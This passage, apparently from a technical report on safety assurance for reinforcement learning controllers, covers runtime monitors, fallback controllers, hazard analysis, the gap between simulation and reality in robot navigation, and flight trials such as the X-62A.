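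Policies with memory are even harder to verify. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next, so the verifier has to determine which internal states can occur. If it includes impossible ones, it may report failures that could never happen. Marzari and colleagues also list transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and teams of cooperating robots as open problems.

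### What a proof rests on

Most methods assume that the model of the dynamics is known and accurate. The docking proof uses simplified orbital equations with no disturbances, and it checks the speed limit only at each time step. For the flare policy, engineers could prove a safe touchdown for every gust within a stated range. But if stronger gusts occur once in 100,000 flight hours, that proof, like a simulated test, cannot by itself show that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour.

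The *specification* may also be wrong or incomplete, as with the ACAS Xu property that was too strict. The docking certificate guarantees docking, but not that it happens quickly. Mandal and colleagues set β to 1 and ε to 10⁻⁷. If V stayed above 0 outside the goal, those values would guarantee docking within 10 million steps. The policies in their simulations typically needed 50 to 60 steps, but the certificate does not prove that figure.

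The docking proof also assumes perfect sensors, since the policy receives the spacecraft's exact position and velocity. Engineers can allow for a bounded measurement error by proving that the conditions hold for every reading within that error, but this makes the conditions harder to satisfy. The proof would still not cover sensor failures that the engineers did not model.

Finally, the arithmetic in the proof has to match the arithmetic on the onboard computer. Reluplex uses rounded numbers for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct answer. VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a right one, and one of its problem sets is designed to catch verifiers that claim false proofs. Some tools, such as PyRAT, account for rounding in their calculations, but the installed network may still round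 differently from the verified one. Near 1, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 10⁻⁷ apart, the same size as the decrease that the docking certificate requires at each step, so in principle even a tiny difference in rounding could invalidate the proof.

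## Experiments with runtime monitors and fallback controllers

In *runtime assurance*, engineers place a trusted monitor between an untrusted controller and the machine, and the monitor replaces or corrects commands that would lead to an unsafe state. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes this as separating a controller built for performance from a filter built for safety. Developers then have to verify only the monitor and its means of recovery, which can be much simpler than a neural-network policy. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) argues that this lets engineers use new kinds of controller sooner, because methods for verifying them have historically arrived years or decades after the controllers themselves.

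### When the monitor has to step in

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to brake, by the same formula as for the warehouse robot, plus 2 metres if the brakes take effect 0.2 seconds after the monitor's decision. The monitor therefore has to act at least 12 metres from the wall.

At 11 metres the robot has not yet hit anything, but a collision is already unavoidable. After the delay it has 9 metres left and reaches the wall at about 3 metres per second. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, therefore distinguish states that break no safety limit now from the smaller set of states in which the system can still stay safe. With d as the distance to the wall and v as the speed, the robot is in the smaller set if

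h = d − 0.2v − v²/10 ≥ 0.

The monitor repeats the same steps in every control cycle:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the machine by the next check.
3. It determines whether a safe recovery would still be possible from there.
4. If so, it passes the command on unchanged. If not, it sends a recovery command or a corrected one.

The prediction matters because the robot moves between checks. With ten checks a second, it travels 1 metre between one check and the next. At 12.5 metres it could still stop, but by the next check it would be at 11.5 metres, too close to stop.

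The monitor can use a formula such as h in the third step, or it can simulate the recovery. In one of Hamilton and colleagues' tasks, balancing a pendulum, the monitor simulates up to 100 steps under the backup controller and intervenes if any of them breaks the limit. Simulation needs more computing time, but for a complicated machine it is hard to find a formula that isn't overly cautious.

### Switching and correcting

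In the *Simplex architecture*, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, the monitor switches to a separate backup controller when the policy's command would leave the system with no safe way to recover. The backup usually performs the task less well. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) also describes a latched version, in which the backup keeps control until the system meets stated conditions. This prevents rapid switching back and forth.

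ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, sets out this arrangement for aircraft. ASTM first published it in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft and broadened it in 2021. The untrusted part, which the standard calls a complex function, can be a reinforcement learning policy or conventional software too complicated to verify fully. A safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions surround it, and the developer has to assure these by established methods.

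A *barrier-function filter* corrects the policy's command instead of switching to another controller. At each step it finds the command u that is closest to the policy's command and keeps the system safe:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Here h is positive in safe states, which is the opposite sign from the barrier functions used in proofs. Its rate of change under command u is ḣ. The function α is zero when h is zero and grows with h. The safety margin h can therefore shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero.

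For the robot, ignoring the delay, h = d − v²/10. With α(h) = h, the constraint limits the acceleration a to

a ≤ 5(h/v − 1).

The table shows this limit for a robot travelling at 10 metres per second.

| Distance to wall | h | Highest acceleration the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 | 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

If the policy commands a constant speed, the filter starts slowing the robot gradually at 20 metres. A Simplex monitor would wait until 10 metres and brake as hard as possible. The filter slows the robot more smoothly, but it intervenes earlier and in situations where the policy might have braked in time by itself.

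### Policies that come to depend on the monitor

Developers can also keep the monitor active during training, so that the policy never crashes while it explores. But if the monitor replaces every dangerous command, those commands have no bad consequences, and the policy may never learn to avoid them.

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies to measure this effect, using ten seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, monitor and training method. The tasks were balancing the pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions under a speed limit. Some policies trained without a monitor, some with one, and some with one plus a penalty each time it intervened. The researchers then ran every policy 100 times with the monitor on and 100 times with it off. The table shows results for PPO with a Simplex monitor that simulates the recovery.

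| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success, monitor on | Success, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Policies trained with a monitor sometimes came to depend on it, and whether they did varied with the seed. The penalty made dependence less likely but did not always prevent it in two-dimensional docking.

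Success rates can also hide a policy's dependence on its monitor. With a Simplex monitor that used a formula and no penalty, policies docked in two dimensions in 85% of runs with the monitor on and 83% with it off. But with it off, they broke the speed limit in an average of 155 of 230 time steps. With the penalty, they broke it about once per run and docked slightly more often. An assessor therefore needs to know how often the monitor intervenes as well as how often the policy succeeds.

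In another variant, the training algorithm recorded the monitor's command as if the policy had chosen it. When run without the monitor, PPO policies trained this way kept the pendulum within its limits for an average of only 65 of 200 steps.

Training with a penalty for unsafe states and no monitor was consistently among the best methods. This is a reason to add the monitor after training when the policy is trained in simulation, where crashes do no damage. The developer would still need to test the policy and monitor together.

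*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports an experiment in which the monitor was more useful. Its policies choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits save communication. Removing the monitor and its training penalty cut a simulated quadrotor's average wait from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds and tripled a measure of how far the quadrotor strayed. But in a version of the pendulum task with a fixed wait, the monitor overrode the policy in 80.6% of steps, so a good result from such a system mostly reflects its conventional controller.

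### Choosing only among certified controllers

A developer can avoid having to correct a policy's actions by giving it only safe options. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) built 81 conventional controllers for a simulated quadcopter that has to fly to a point and hover. A learned policy selects one of them every 0.1 seconds.

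Switching between controllers can make a system unstable even if each one is stable alone. Tsai and colleagues therefore required all 81 controllers to share one Lyapunov function, which keeps the tracking error within a certified region whatever the order of switching. The policy can then choose controllers badly, or even at random during training, without pushing the error out of that region. In 700 simulated runs without disturbances, including some that started close to the boundary, the quadcopter's tracking error never left the region.

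The certificate assumes an exact model and motors that never reach their limits. It does not cover wind, delay or differences between the model and the aircraft, so Tsai and colleagues tested these separately. They compared the learned policy with one fixed controller from the same set and with a second learned policy, whose controllers were individually stable but had no common certificate. Each cell gives the share of runs that stayed physically safe, followed by the share that reached the target by a deadline.

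| Condition | Fixed controller | Learned, certified set | Learned, uncertified set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100% / 100% | 100% / 82% | 100% / 100% |
| Model mismatch | 100% / 20% | 100% / 22.5% | 100% / 6.5% |
| Sensing delay of 60 ms | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 2% / 81.5% |
| Mismatch, wind, noise and delay | 100% / 10% | 100% / 12.5% | 0% / 0% |

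No policy stayed safe with a delay of 100 milliseconds. All of them stayed safe in wind of 3 metres per second, but none met the deadline.

The uncertified set also contained a wider range of controllers, including more aggressive ones, which usually tolerate delay less well, so its failures may have little to do with the missing certificate. The learned policies had only 40 test scenarios per condition, so even a policy with no failures in a condition could have a true failure rate of about 7%.

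The fixed controller was as safe as the learned policy. Without disturbances, learning reduced the average hovering error by about 18%, from 13.3 to 10.9 millimetres, but the learned policy missed more deadlines in wind. Restricting the policy in this way protects against bad choices but also limits how much learning can improve the result.

### Monitors based on uncertainty

Some monitors use a network's estimate of its own uncertainty. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find the four corners of a runway in a camera image and to give a standard deviation for each coordinate. A conventional calculation then finds the aircraft's position from the corners. A landing policy could use this position, though the network itself is not a policy.

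The standard deviations were fairly accurate on images similar to the training data. On unfamiliar images, however, such a network can output a small standard deviation even when its estimate is wrong, so a monitor that relies on the standard deviation may miss errors when it is most needed.

Valentin and colleagues therefore added a consistency check adapted from satellite navigation. It finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four runway corners predicted by the network, calculates where the corners should appear from that position and orientation, and raises an alarm if they are too far from the predictions. In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position could match all four corners, so the check rejected the result. When the researchers added the same error to their other test images, the check clearly separated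 the faulty results from the normal ones.

The check misses errors that are consistent with one another. Four corners give eight coordinates, and fitting the aircraft's position and orientation uses six of them, which leaves only two to reveal an inconsistency. For example, if all four corners shift sideways together, they closely match the view from an aircraft pointing in a slightly different direction, so the check accepts the wrong answer. Even with a correct position, the flare policy could choose a dangerous command, which neither the uncertainty estimate nor the consistency check would detect.

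A monitor can also allow for errors in its own predictions. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, did this for a PPO policy that controls the throttle of a simulated F-16 fighter. Using a method called *conformal prediction*, they measured how far a simple model's airspeed predictions were from the simulated airspeed, then chose a margin large enough to cover 70% of the errors. During flight, the monitor searches for a throttle setting that meets the speed requirement even with the worst error inside that margin.

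In the hardest test, the aircraft had to stay within 2% of its target speed for the last five seconds. It did so in 12 of 20 runs without a monitor, 15 with a simple limit on throttle changes, and 19 with the conformal monitor. The difference between 15 and 19 could easily be chance, and one failure in 20 runs is consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 22%. The monitor's margin came from normal flight, but the hardest test changed the aerodynamic model and added noise and delay. The 70% coverage may therefore not hold there. In normal flight, the aircraft took 6.3 seconds to settle at a new speed with the conformal monitor, up from 2.3 seconds without it.

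### A hazard analysis for the X-62A

Hobbs and colleagues analysed how a whole monitored system could fail in a hypothetical flight test on a Learjet or the X-62A, a modified F-16 that has since flown with learned policies. A learned policy would steer the test aircraft into formation with a second aircraft flown by a pilot. A barrier-function filter would prevent collisions and keep the test aircraft inside the test area. A separate envelope monitor would return control to a safety pilot if the aircraft broke limits such as those on speed or roll angle, and the safety pilot could also take over at any time.

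The researchers used systems-theoretic process analysis, which looks for dangerous interactions between parts as well as broken parts. For each signal, the analyst asks what would happen if it were wrong, missing, too early, too late, or lasted too long or too short a time. Several of the resulting scenarios need no mistake by the policy:

- A faulty position report misleads the policy, the filter and the envelope monitor together.
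- The filter's calculation takes too long, and its correction arrives late.
- An engineer switches the filter off and on again when the aircraft are already too close, so no safe command exists.
- The filter sends a speed in feet per second to a component that expects knots.
- The filter directs the aircraft into the other aircraft's jet wash, which its safety limits do not include.

The safety pilot's view out of the window is the remedy for the faulty position report because it is an independent source of information. The plan therefore allows flights only in daylight and good visibility. An uncrewed aircraft would need another independent source.

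The analysis identifies possible failures but does not estimate how often they would happen. Hobbs and colleagues left the designers to decide what rates of missed dangers and false alarms are acceptable.

### Why the failure rates may not multiply

Suppose a policy makes 10⁻³ dangerous demands per hour, meaning commands that would cause harm if nothing intervened, and the monitor or its backup fails in 10⁻⁴ of them. If the two failures are independent, the rate of harmful failures is

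10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

This is the limit for hazardous failures of a large aeroplane. But one cause may make both fail, like the heavy rain in the earlier example of a learned flight controller. Let c be the fraction of dangerous demands whose cause also disables the monitor. With λ as the demand rate and q as the monitor's failure probability otherwise, the combined rate is

λ[c + (1 − c)q].

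If only 1% of the demands on the monitor have a cause that also makes the monitor fail, the combined failure rate is about 10⁻⁵ per hour, 100 times higher than if the failures were independent. Making the monitor ten times more reliable on the other demands would barely change this rate.

The X-62A position report is one such shared cause, and a shared model is another. Suppose the robot's policy was trained in a simulator with dry floors, and the monitor uses the same braking figure of 5 metres per second squared. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the policy approaches the wall too fast and the monitor intervenes too late, at 12 metres, because both are based on dry-floor braking. The robot hits the wall at about 7 metres per second. Separate sensors would help with the first cause but not the second. To address the second, the monitor would have to use the worst braking the robot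 might encounter, or measure the floor's grip.

Training can also raise λ, because a policy can come to depend on the monitor. If the developer measures the demand rate of one policy and then installs another that depends on the monitor in this way, the old calculation no longer applies.

### The cost of false alarms

A more cautious monitor intervenes more often when nothing is wrong. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the monitor switches to the fallback controller unnecessarily 3.6 times an hour. If a dangerous situation occurs once every 1,000 hours, that is 3,600 unnecessary interventions for each necessary one.

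For a warehouse robot, false alarms mostly waste time, although operators may eventually switch off a monitor that keeps stopping work. In the air or in traffic, an unnecessary manoeuvre can itself be dangerous. At 3.6 false alarms an hour, if each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing an accident, they would cause 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ accidents an hour, 36 times the monitor's target rate of 10⁻⁷.

Engineers can require three alarms in a row before the monitor acts. This keeps it from reacting to many brief sensor errors, but at ten checks a second it delays the response by 0.2 seconds. The robot would travel another 2 metres in that time, so the monitor would have to start reacting 14 metres from the wall, where it would raise more alarms.

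### Tasks with no safe fallback state

The robot in the braking example can always recover by stopping if the monitor acts early enough. Many machines can't make themselves safe this way. A walking robot that loses power mid-step falls over, a spacecraft that switches off its thrusters near a target may drift into it, and an aeroplane has to keep flying until it lands.

A monitor for the flare policy could make the aeroplane climb away and try again, but engines take several seconds to reach full thrust, and close to the ground the aeroplane may touch the runway first. The fallback would then have to be a second landing controller that can take over in mid-flare, at whatever speed and angle the aeroplane has, and land it safely. The manufacturer would have to develop that controller to level A. The learned policy would be worth adding only if it landed the aeroplane better than the fallback.

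## Robot navigation in simulation and in the real world

Most of the training experiments, failure searches and monitor tests described so far took place in simulators. Their results apply to a physical robot only if it behaves much like its simulated version. The *simulation-to-reality gap* is the difference in a policy's behaviour or success rate between the simulator and the physical system. Researchers measure it by running the same navigation method in both.

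### Finding objects in six homes

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) tested a small wheeled robot in six homes it had never mapped. In each episode, the robot had to find a chair, sofa, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. At each step it could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within 1 metre of the right kind of object, after no more than 200 steps and 20 collisions.

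The researchers compared three methods:

- The *classical* method uses a depth camera to build a map, marks recognised objects on it and heads for the nearest unexplored area. A conventional planner chooses each movement.
- The *modular* method uses the same map and planner, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses where to search.
- The *end-to-end* method uses a neural network to turn camera images directly into movements.

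Each method ran 60 episodes in the real homes. The simulated results come from 1,093 episodes in 20 digitised homes.

| Method | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The two end-to-end figures come from different networks. Gervet and colleagues trained four versions and tested each for ten episodes in one real home. The versions differed in their camera settings, the images used to train their object recogniser, and whether reinforcement learning followed an initial stage of imitating people.

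| Version | Camera settings | Recogniser trained on | Policy training | Simulation | One real home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benchmark's | Simulated images | Imitation, then reinforcement | 77% | 0% |
| 2 | Robot's | Simulated images | Imitation, then reinforcement | 71% | 0% |
| 3 | Robot's | Real images | Imitation, then reinforcement | 61% | 10% |
| 4 | Robot's | Real images | Imitation only | 48% | 30% |

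The 77% is version 1's success rate in simulation, and the 23% is version 4's across all six real homes. Version 4 had reached 48% in simulation, and version 1 never found its object in the one real home where it ran. Reinforcement learning raised success in simulation from 48% to 61%. It appeared to lower success in the real world, but the difference there was one success with it against three without, which could easily be chance.

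The experiment does not support a simple conclusion about reinforcement learning, because the end-to-end network that did badly in the six homes was trained only by imitation, and the most successful system included a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

Gervet and colleagues attribute the difference to the policies' inputs. Simulated images do not look enough like real ones. A recogniser trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on a standard accuracy measure when tested on similar images, but only 0.10 on real ones. The modular policy receives a map with 5-centimetre cells instead of images, and a map of a room looks much the same whether it comes from real or simulated images.

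Even the modular method failed for different reasons in simulation and in the real world. Five of its six real-world failures came from the depth camera. Noise sometimes closed off a doorway on the map, and reflections in mirrors and televisions caused other mapping errors. The simulator used perfect depth measurements, so it never produced these failures. Most simulated failures came from unrecognised objects and flaws in the digitised homes. Fixing every failure seen in simulation would therefore have prevented at most one of the six real-world failures.

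### Failures per day

Gervet and colleagues allowed 15 minutes per episode. At that pace, a robot could make 32 searches in an eight-hour day, and with a success rate of 90% it would fail in

32 × (1 − 0.90) = 3.2 searches a day.

The modular method would need a success rate of about 99.9% to fail only once in 30 working days. Because it was tested in only 60 episodes, its failure rate is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 20%, or roughly one to seven failures a day.

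These failures exclude most collisions, since an episode could contain 20 and still count as a success. The table gives total collisions, summed from the published record of each episode.

| Method | Failed searches per day | Average collisions per search | Searches without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4 of 60 |
| Modular | 3.2 | 4.7 | 6 of 60 |
| End-to-end | 24.5 | 14.6 | 0 of 60 |

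The modular robot would therefore record about 150 collisions a day. It was light, and because it detected collisions with a laser scanner, some of these may have been near misses. But if any recorded collision counts as unsafe, its reliability was 10% per search, despite its 90% success rate.

The classical method's lower success rate may also be partly due to chance. In ten episodes, exactly one of the classical and modular methods failed, and in eight of those it was the classical method. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

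### Whether simulators rank policies correctly

A simulator that gives the wrong success rate can still help a developer choose between policies if the better ones in simulation are also better in reality. Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested this in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) with nine policies trained by reinforcement learning to drive a small robot to a given point. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a room in three ways and made a digital copy of each arrangement with a 3D camera. Each policy made 45 runs in the real room and 45 in the digital copies, for a total of 810.

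The researchers first ran the simulator with mostly the same settings as a 2019 public navigation contest. Almost every policy succeeded nearly all the time in simulation, but success rates on the real robot varied widely, and the correlation between the two was only 0.18. A second score, which also rewards short routes, had a correlation of 0.60. Even so, 9 of the 36 pairs of policies ranked in the opposite order on the real robot.

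One reason was a flaw in the simulator. When a simulated robot drove into an obstacle, it slid along the surface instead of stopping. The simulator then measured the movement as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through a wall. Policies learned to take shortcuts by driving into obstacles and sliding around them. On the real robot, a bump sensor stops the wheels on contact.

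Kadian and colleagues repeated the simulated runs under 22 combinations of settings and compared each with the existing real runs. The settings that matched best had no sliding and no simulated motor noise. They raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.84 for success and from 0.60 to 0.88 for the route score, and reduced the reversed pairs from nine to five. However, Kadian and colleagues chose these settings using the same nine policies and the same room, so the match could be worse for a new policy or building.

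Kadian and colleagues' results are milder than their claim that policies which exploit sliding fail disastrously in reality. The three policies trained with sliding had route scores of 0.70 to 0.80 in the simulated room with sliding switched on, and 0.58 to 0.64 on the real robot. Sliding made them look better than they were, but they still worked on the real robot, where the six policies trained without it scored 0.33 to 0.74.

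### How small errors add up over an episode

A simulator can be nearly right at every step and still give a very wrong success rate for the whole episode. *Total variation* measures how far apart two probability distributions are by taking the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If a real wheel slips in three steps out of 1,000, a simulated one slips in two, and everything else is identical, the total variation is 0.001.

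Suppose the simulator and reality differ by at most ε at each step, whatever the state and action. It is then possible to pair simulated and real outcomes so that they agree with probability at least 1 − ε. If the same policy starts from the same state in both, the paired episodes agree for all H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. Their results can differ only if they disagree at some step, so

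|P(success in reality) − P(success in simulation)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ εH.

With ε = 0.001 and H = 500, εH is 0.5. A policy that succeeds in 90% of simulated episodes might therefore succeed in only 40% of real ones. The tighter middle expression limits the difference to 0.39, so real success could still fall to 51%.

This is a worst case, in which a single departure from the simulation makes the episode fail. Driving beside an open staircase may be close to this worst case. In a wide corridor, the policy can usually correct a departure at the next step, so the success rate hardly changes.

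The size of ε also depends on what the policy observes. A simulated image almost never matches a camera image pixel for pixel, so ε is close to 1 for a policy that uses raw images, and the bound is useless. Two maps with 5-centimetre cells can match exactly, so ε can be lower for a policy that uses maps. This is consistent with the modular policy working better in real homes, although the bound does not predict how much better.

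A low failure rate in simulation transfers to the real world only if ε is very small. To keep the difference over 500 steps below one in 10,000, ε must be no more than 2 × 10⁻⁷. By the zero-failure formula, ruling out even one unmodelled event of that probability takes about 15 million real steps. Gervet and colleagues' robot, which takes at most 200 steps in each 15-minute episode, would need almost 19,000 hours.

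### Ways to narrow the gap

In *domain randomisation*, developers vary the simulator's properties from one episode to the next, so that the policy has to work across the whole range. X-Nav, for example, varies floor friction and body mass. The robot that drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second might be trained with braking that varies between 2.5 and 5 metres per second squared. If the policy cannot tell which value applies, it has to start braking 20 metres from the wall instead of 10. This makes the robot safer on a wet floor but slower on a dry one. It can still crash on ice or in other conditions the developers did not think to include.

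Randomisation is easiest when developers can describe the variation with a few numbers. Gervet and colleagues consider it an open problem whether developers can randomise images of entire houses well enough.

Unrealistic variation may also make a policy worse. When Gervet and colleagues added a standard model of depth-camera noise during training, real-world performance fell, probably because the model did not match their camera. Kadian and colleagues had earlier found mixed results for motor noise. With a depth camera, the policy trained with full motor noise had a better real-world route score than the one trained with none (0.74 against 0.64), but with an ordinary colour camera it had a worse score (0.44 against 0.61). The noise-free policies had also trained with sliding, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of noise and sliding. Gervet and colleagues left out motor noise, citing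 this earlier work as having found that it hurt real-world performance.

*System identification* means measuring the physical machine and setting the simulator to match. For example, engineers could measure how quickly the robot stops on its own warehouse floor. This makes the simulator more accurate for the properties they measure, but only under the conditions at the time, and the floor may later get wet or the tyres may wear down. The measurements may also lead to a poor model. Kadian and colleagues modelled motor noise from motion-capture measurements, yet their simulator predicted reality best with the noise switched off.

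In *real-world fine-tuning*, developers continue training on the physical robot, which avoids simulator error. Gervet and colleagues point out that learning from real experience is expensive, slow and potentially unsafe, and that mobile robots need constant supervision. The reinforcement learning stage of their end-to-end method took 150 million simulated steps, which would take one physical robot more than 21 years, working day and night at the pace of their trials. Fine-tuning can use far fewer steps, but a month of it will probably teach the policy nothing about a hazard that occurs once in ten years. As with any retraining, the developer also has to repeat the earlier tests and proofs.

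Gervet and colleagues recommend instead giving the policy a simplified input, such as a map, that looks the same in simulation and reality. The policy then depends on whatever produces that input. If a mirror causes a bed to appear on the map where there is a wall, the policy cannot detect the mistake.

### The BARN challenge, 2022 to 2026

The Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation (BARN) Challenge has compared simulated and physical performance every year since 2022. Teams write software for the same wheeled robot, a Jackal with a laser scanner, which must cross a field of obstacles with only a few centimetres of clearance. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the first contest, and the organisers' later reports have the same main title.

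In the simulated qualifier, each entry makes ten runs on each of 50 unseen courses. A collision or a failure to arrive scores zero, and faster successes score more, up to a fixed maximum. An entry with 97% of the maximum score must therefore have succeeded in at least 97% of its runs. The final uses three physical courses built from cardboard boxes. Each team makes five timed runs on each course, and the organisers count the best three from each, for a total out of nine.

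| Year | Best in simulation | Share of maximum score | Winner of the physical final | Best learned entry in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Temple University (reinforcement learning) | 96.6% | University of Texas at Austin (classical), 8/9 | Temple, 2/9 |
| 2023 | KU Leuven and Flanders Make (classical) | 99.6% | The same team, 9/9 | Inventec, 6/9 |
| 2024 | KAIST (imitation learning) | 95.2% | The same team, 6/9 | KAIST, 6/9 |
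| 2025 | FSMT | 97.6% | RRSL (classical) | None |
| 2026 | IN2BOT (classical) | 99.5% | The same team, 7/9 | None |

Temple's 2022 entry had the largest fall. It came first in the simulated qualifier but last in the physical final, where it often collided with obstacles. Its policy had been trained with PPO in a simulated lobby with 34 moving pedestrians, on a robot smaller than the competition's Jackal. The team blamed this difference in size and the tighter physical courses, since the simulated ones had included open spaces. Most collisions were light grazes along the side, which fits the size explanation. But the qualifier also used a simulated Jackal, so robot size cannot be the only cause.

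The classical systems struggled too. The organisers had planned to run the qualifying software unchanged, but none of the three finalists could complete a single physical run that way. The organisers then gave each team 30 minutes per course to adjust its settings, followed by a 30-minute session for the timed runs. The Texas team planned to keep adjusting for the first 20 minutes of that session, until it found settings that worked. Temple's team could not retrain a network on site. It added a simple rule that turned the robot towards open space when it came too close to an obstacle, but found no settings that worked throughout a course.

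Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2023) report that only the winning program earned a perfect score. It compared 2,000 possible arcs with the current laser readings and steered along those that were clear. Inventec came second with a learned driving network. Its team expected the network to do badly in unfamiliar places, so they added a form of runtime assurance, a check that predicted the next 20 steps and made the robot back up before a collision. Inventec's robot completed all six counted runs on the first two courses and none on the third.

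A learned system has won only once so far, in 2024. According to Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2024), the KAIST team trained a network in simulation to imitate the 2023 winner's program. They added random errors to the program's commands so that the training examples included recoveries from mistakes. For the physical courses, they added a conventional safety check that could slow, turn or reverse the robot. The robot finished all ten runs on the first two courses but failed all five on the third, which was extremely difficult.

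In 2025 and 2026, every finalist used classical methods. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) also had the teams make an extra run on each course without adjusting their software beforehand. Only one of these 12 runs succeeded.

Counting the best three of five runs makes the finalists look more reliable than they were. Across all 15 timed runs, the winner succeeded 12 times in 2023, ten times in 2024 and seven times in 2026. The organisers made the courses harder in 2024 and again in 2026, so these figures do not show that the robots got worse. But the 2026 winner failed at most two of its 500 simulated runs, compared with eight of its 15 timed physical runs and all three runs without adjustment. It also took about five times as long as a person driving the robot by remote control. The gap between simulation and the real world therefore affects conventional software as well as learned policies.

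### Whether the gap has narrowed

The learned entries improved from 2/9 in 2022 to 6/9 in the next two years, on different courses. But the later networks learned by imitating a program or from recorded driving, and both also used conventional safety checks. Among the top three teams of each year, only Temple's in 2022 used reinforcement learning, so the contest provides no recent measurement of how well reinforcement learning policies transfer to a physical robot.

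Xiao and colleagues think classical systems still outperform learned ones because engineers can inspect, debug and adjust them on site, which helps with precise manoeuvres in tight spaces. They expect learning to be more useful for navigating by camera, on rough ground or among people, none of which BARN tests.

Gervet and colleagues' results on camera-based navigation date from 2022, and simulated images and vision networks may have improved since. In 2025 experiments by Badithela and colleagues, simulated trials helped in one case but not in another, which suggests that the value of simulation still depends heavily on the task.

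## Trials in the air, in orbit and in service

Developers have flown reinforcement learning policies on a fighter jet, stratospheric balloons, racing drones, a robot inside the International Space Station and a small satellite. These trials expose a policy to real aerodynamics, sensors and hardware faults. Most were short, and most of the published accounts come from the developers or their sponsors.

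### The X-62A fighter

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 whose modified controls accept commands from experimental software. It became the test aircraft for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2019. ACE uses the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, as its test problem.

The programme started in simulation. The software that won an August 2020 contest between simulated F-16s then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one entry, which switched between several policies, each trained for a particular part of a fight.

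The first real flights followed in December 2022. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, counted 12 between 1 and 16 December, split between ACE and its own programme on longer-range combat. All the opponents were simulated. Four developers supplied software for ACE, and a safety pilot on board could take over. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he did not specify.

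In 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots. It began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. According to an Air Force news release (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*), the safety pilots never had to switch off the software during the dogfights.

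*Autonomy for the World*, a case study by Shield AI, one of the developers, describes how the company's policies trained by reinforcement learning in millions of simulated dogfights a day, against opponents that became stronger over time. To be ready for flight, a policy was expected to win more than 90% of its attacking fights and lose fewer than 10% of its defensive ones. The rules for flight tests included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet from other aircraft.

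During early flights, the pilots found that the policy closed in too aggressively before firing its simulated gun. The engineers added a limit on closing speed based on distance to the opponent and retrained the policy. Shield AI says precision and safety improved immediately, but gives no figures. The episode suggests that a flight without an intervention can still include behaviour the pilots consider wrong.

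Kohler counts 21 test flights. If one frozen policy had made all of them without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 13% per flight. But the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, and Shield AI's engineers adjusted their policies from one flight to the next, so the flights tested a series of different systems. They are better evidence for the test procedure, in which safety pilots and limits let engineers try new policies quickly, than for the reliability of any one policy.

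The trials also left out much of real combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents.

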